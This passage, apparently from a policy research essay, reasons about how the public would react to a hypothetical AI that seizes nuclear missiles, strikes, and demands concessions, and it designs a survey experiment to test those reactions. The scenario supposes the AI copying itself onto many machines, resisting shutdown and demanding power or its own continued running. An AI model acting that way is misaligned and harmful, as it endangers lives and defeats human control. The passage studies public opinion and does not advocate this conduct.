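If people instead accept that no government ordered the attack, their desire to retaliate may depend on whether they see the AI as an enemy or as a machine that malfunctioned. In the East China Sea experiment, a pilot's death made Americans more willing to use force if China had caused it, but not if a storm had. This suggests that people who see an AI's attack as a malfunction would be less eager to retaliate than people who see it as the act of an enemy. An ultimatum from the AI should make most people more likely to see it as an enemy, because a demand looks deliberate.

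McDermott and colleagues' theory of revenge makes no clear prediction about anger at an AI attacker. People who want the enemy to suffer but doubt that software can suffer would get little satisfaction from destroying it. But many people might also see an AI as united and incapable of change, especially if it had copied itself onto many machines, and according to the theory, that kind of enemy arouses the most hatred. A survey would therefore have to measure these emotions directly.

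Slovic and colleagues linked punitiveness to support for force in general, so punitive people would probably be the first to support an attack on an AI. This is uncertain, though, because punitiveness is about punishing people for what they did, and an AI, unlike Iran, has no citizens to blame. Zwald and colleagues' results suggest that people would not simply blame whoever was nominally in charge of the AI, so punitive people might want its makers tried and imprisoned instead.

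The lack of an enemy population also removes a reason for restraint. In the 2024 Iran survey, a higher civilian death toll somewhat reduced support for the strike when many soldiers were at risk. Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* describes a conjoint experiment in which Allison, Herzog and Sukin varied a military strike's civilian deaths, chance of success and type of weapon. Americans preferred strikes that killed fewer civilians, even when those strikes were less likely to succeed. A strike on an isolated site full of computers might kill almost nobody, so more people would probably support it than would support bombing an enemy city.

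That inference supports a conventional strike much more than a nuclear one. Allison and his co-authors found that the type of weapon affected people's choices even when deaths and effectiveness were equal. Most respondents in the Syrian study chose conventional missiles when a nuclear strike would work no better. Computers are not especially hard to destroy, so a government could rarely argue that it needed a nuclear weapon. It could argue this if the AI controlled missiles in hardened silos, and support for a nuclear strike would then probably be higher.

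### Pressure to give way

An AI might keep copies of itself on computers in several countries, in which case destroying one building would achieve little. In the Syrian study, support for the nuclear strike rose when it was more effective, which suggests that fewer people would support attacking an AI if they doubted that the attack would destroy it. They would not necessarily concede, however. Many of the Syrian study's respondents accepted a conventional strike that would probably fail, but they could not choose to negotiate, so there is no way to tell from the study how many would have given up on force.

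Where the AI runs may matter more than a strike's odds of success, because its computers could be in the attacked country itself or in an allied one. Americans prioritized American lives in the Iran experiments, so they would probably reject a nuclear strike that would kill Americans on American soil. This is the strongest inference about an AI attacker, because it needs no assumption about how people feel towards machines. It also means the public is unlikely to demand full nuclear retaliation unless it blames a foreign state or the AI operates from a hostile country.

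Public support is harder to judge if the AI runs on computers in an allied country such as Germany or Japan, because defending the alliance might mean bombing one of its members. According to RealClearPolitics, 68 per cent of Americans in the Reagan survey supported a military response if someone attacked a NATO ally, after hearing that all members have to respond. But that question was about defending an ally against an outsider. Japanese reluctance to support American nuclear use even after a North Korean strike on Japan suggests that people living near the target would object strongly, though this too is an inference, from one country and one enemy.

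The AI would also still have weapons, and fear of retaliation seems to restrain many people. *Delegating Destruction* suggests that people would fear an AI's threat more than a human leader's. But fear makes giving way sensible only if people also believe it would make them safer.

A small change to the inequality used for demonstrative strikes shows the effect. Let V again be the value of what the attacker demands, H the harm of being seen to yield, C the harm of an attack and p the chance of one if people refuse. Now let q be the chance of an attack even if they yield. They should refuse when:

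V + H > (p − q) × C

Suppose that V + H is 20 and C is 100. Facing a human leader, people might put p at 20 per cent and q at 2 per cent. The right side is then 18, so they should refuse. If an AI raises p by 12 percentage points, about as much as the automatic system did in the British experiment, the right side becomes 30, so they should give way. But if they also think there is a 15 per cent chance that the AI will attack whatever they do, the right side falls to 17, and they should refuse again.

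These figures are invented, apart from the 12-point rise. q may be high, since the public samples in *Out of the Loop* thought automatic systems were more prone to accidental launch, and most Americans in the Morning Consult poll thought AI was unreliable in matters of life and death. This suggests that people would fear an AI attacker more than a human one and trust its promises less. These two effects work against each other, and no existing survey measures the second.

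The content of the demand would probably matter as much as the fear. Ukrainians were willing to accept considerable risk to avoid a government controlled by Russia, but were more open to neutrality. If the same holds for an AI, people would most strongly resist a demand for political power. The AP-NORC poll suggests that keeping AI under human control already matters to most Americans. People might accept a narrower demand, such as leaving a particular group of computers running. But granting it would also protect the attacker, so people who understood this might see it as surrender.

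### Calls to switch it off

Many people would probably want the government to cut the power to the AI's computers, disconnect them from the internet or send soldiers to seize them, rather than go to war or make a concession. This is an inference, because no survey has offered this choice after an armed attack. But it is consistent with Americans' preference for conventional means and fewer civilian deaths, and with Leal and Musgrave's finding that they prefer to answer a cyberattack in kind.

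Peacetime polls are consistent with this. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. After an attack, some would presumably distinguish between the AI that had attacked them and the ones they used at work. Others might want the government to shut down every advanced system, in case another did the same. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries, which hints at how far the public might go. But respondents gave up nothing by saying so, whereas a general shutdown could put some of them out of work.

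Trying to switch off a nuclear-armed AI could also be as risky as a military strike, because the AI might launch in response. In the British experiment, more than four in ten people who knew that crossing Putin's line could trigger an automatic launch still supported crossing it. That suggests a large minority would accept the risk of a shutdown, although the British scenario involved defending an ally and some of these supporters doubted the threat. A survey that presented shutdown as safe and certain to work would repeat a flaw in the Iran experiments, in which one bomb was guaranteed to save every American soldier.

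### A survey that would test the inferences

A factorial experiment with six groups could test the main inferences. Half of the respondents would read that an AI acting alone had seized nuclear missiles, and the other half that a human had. Each half would be split evenly among three versions, in which the attacker had fired one missile that exploded over empty sea, hit a military base, or hit a city. In all six groups, the attacker would make the same demand and have the same number of missiles left.

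A rogue commander who had seized the missiles would be a closer match to the AI than the president of an enemy country, because a country has a population, a territory and a government that can surrender. With the commander as the human attacker, any difference between the two halves would be easier to attribute to the attacker being a machine. A seventh group could read about an enemy state, to connect the results with earlier research.

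Respondents would choose among granting the demand, negotiating, attempting a shutdown or capture, a conventional strike, a limited nuclear strike and full retaliation. The story would give each option's chance of success and risk of another launch, and would say where the attacker was. Respondents would then say whom they blamed, how angry and afraid they were, whether they thought the attacker would keep a promise, and whether they suspected that a government was behind it. A separate question would ask whether they approved of the government's decision, because approval and preference often differ.

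The researchers would need enough people to detect a difference worth knowing about. Suppose that 50 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another want to retaliate. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 sets the risk of mistaking chance for a real difference at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80 per cent. Putting in the numbers gives 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 385 people in each group. Six groups would need 2,310 people, fewer than the 2,957 Americans in the 2024 Iran survey, and a seventh would bring the total to about 2,700.

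With that sample, the researchers could also combine the three target groups and compare everyone who read about an AI with everyone who read about the commander. Each side would have 1,155 people, enough to detect a difference of about 6 points. The study would need more people to test whether the type of attacker matters more in one situation than in another, for instance whether people give way to an AI more readily than to a commander after an explosion at sea but not after the destruction of a city. If the difference between AI and commander were 10 points larger in one situation than in the other, detecting that would take about twice as many people in each group, or roughly 4,600 in all.
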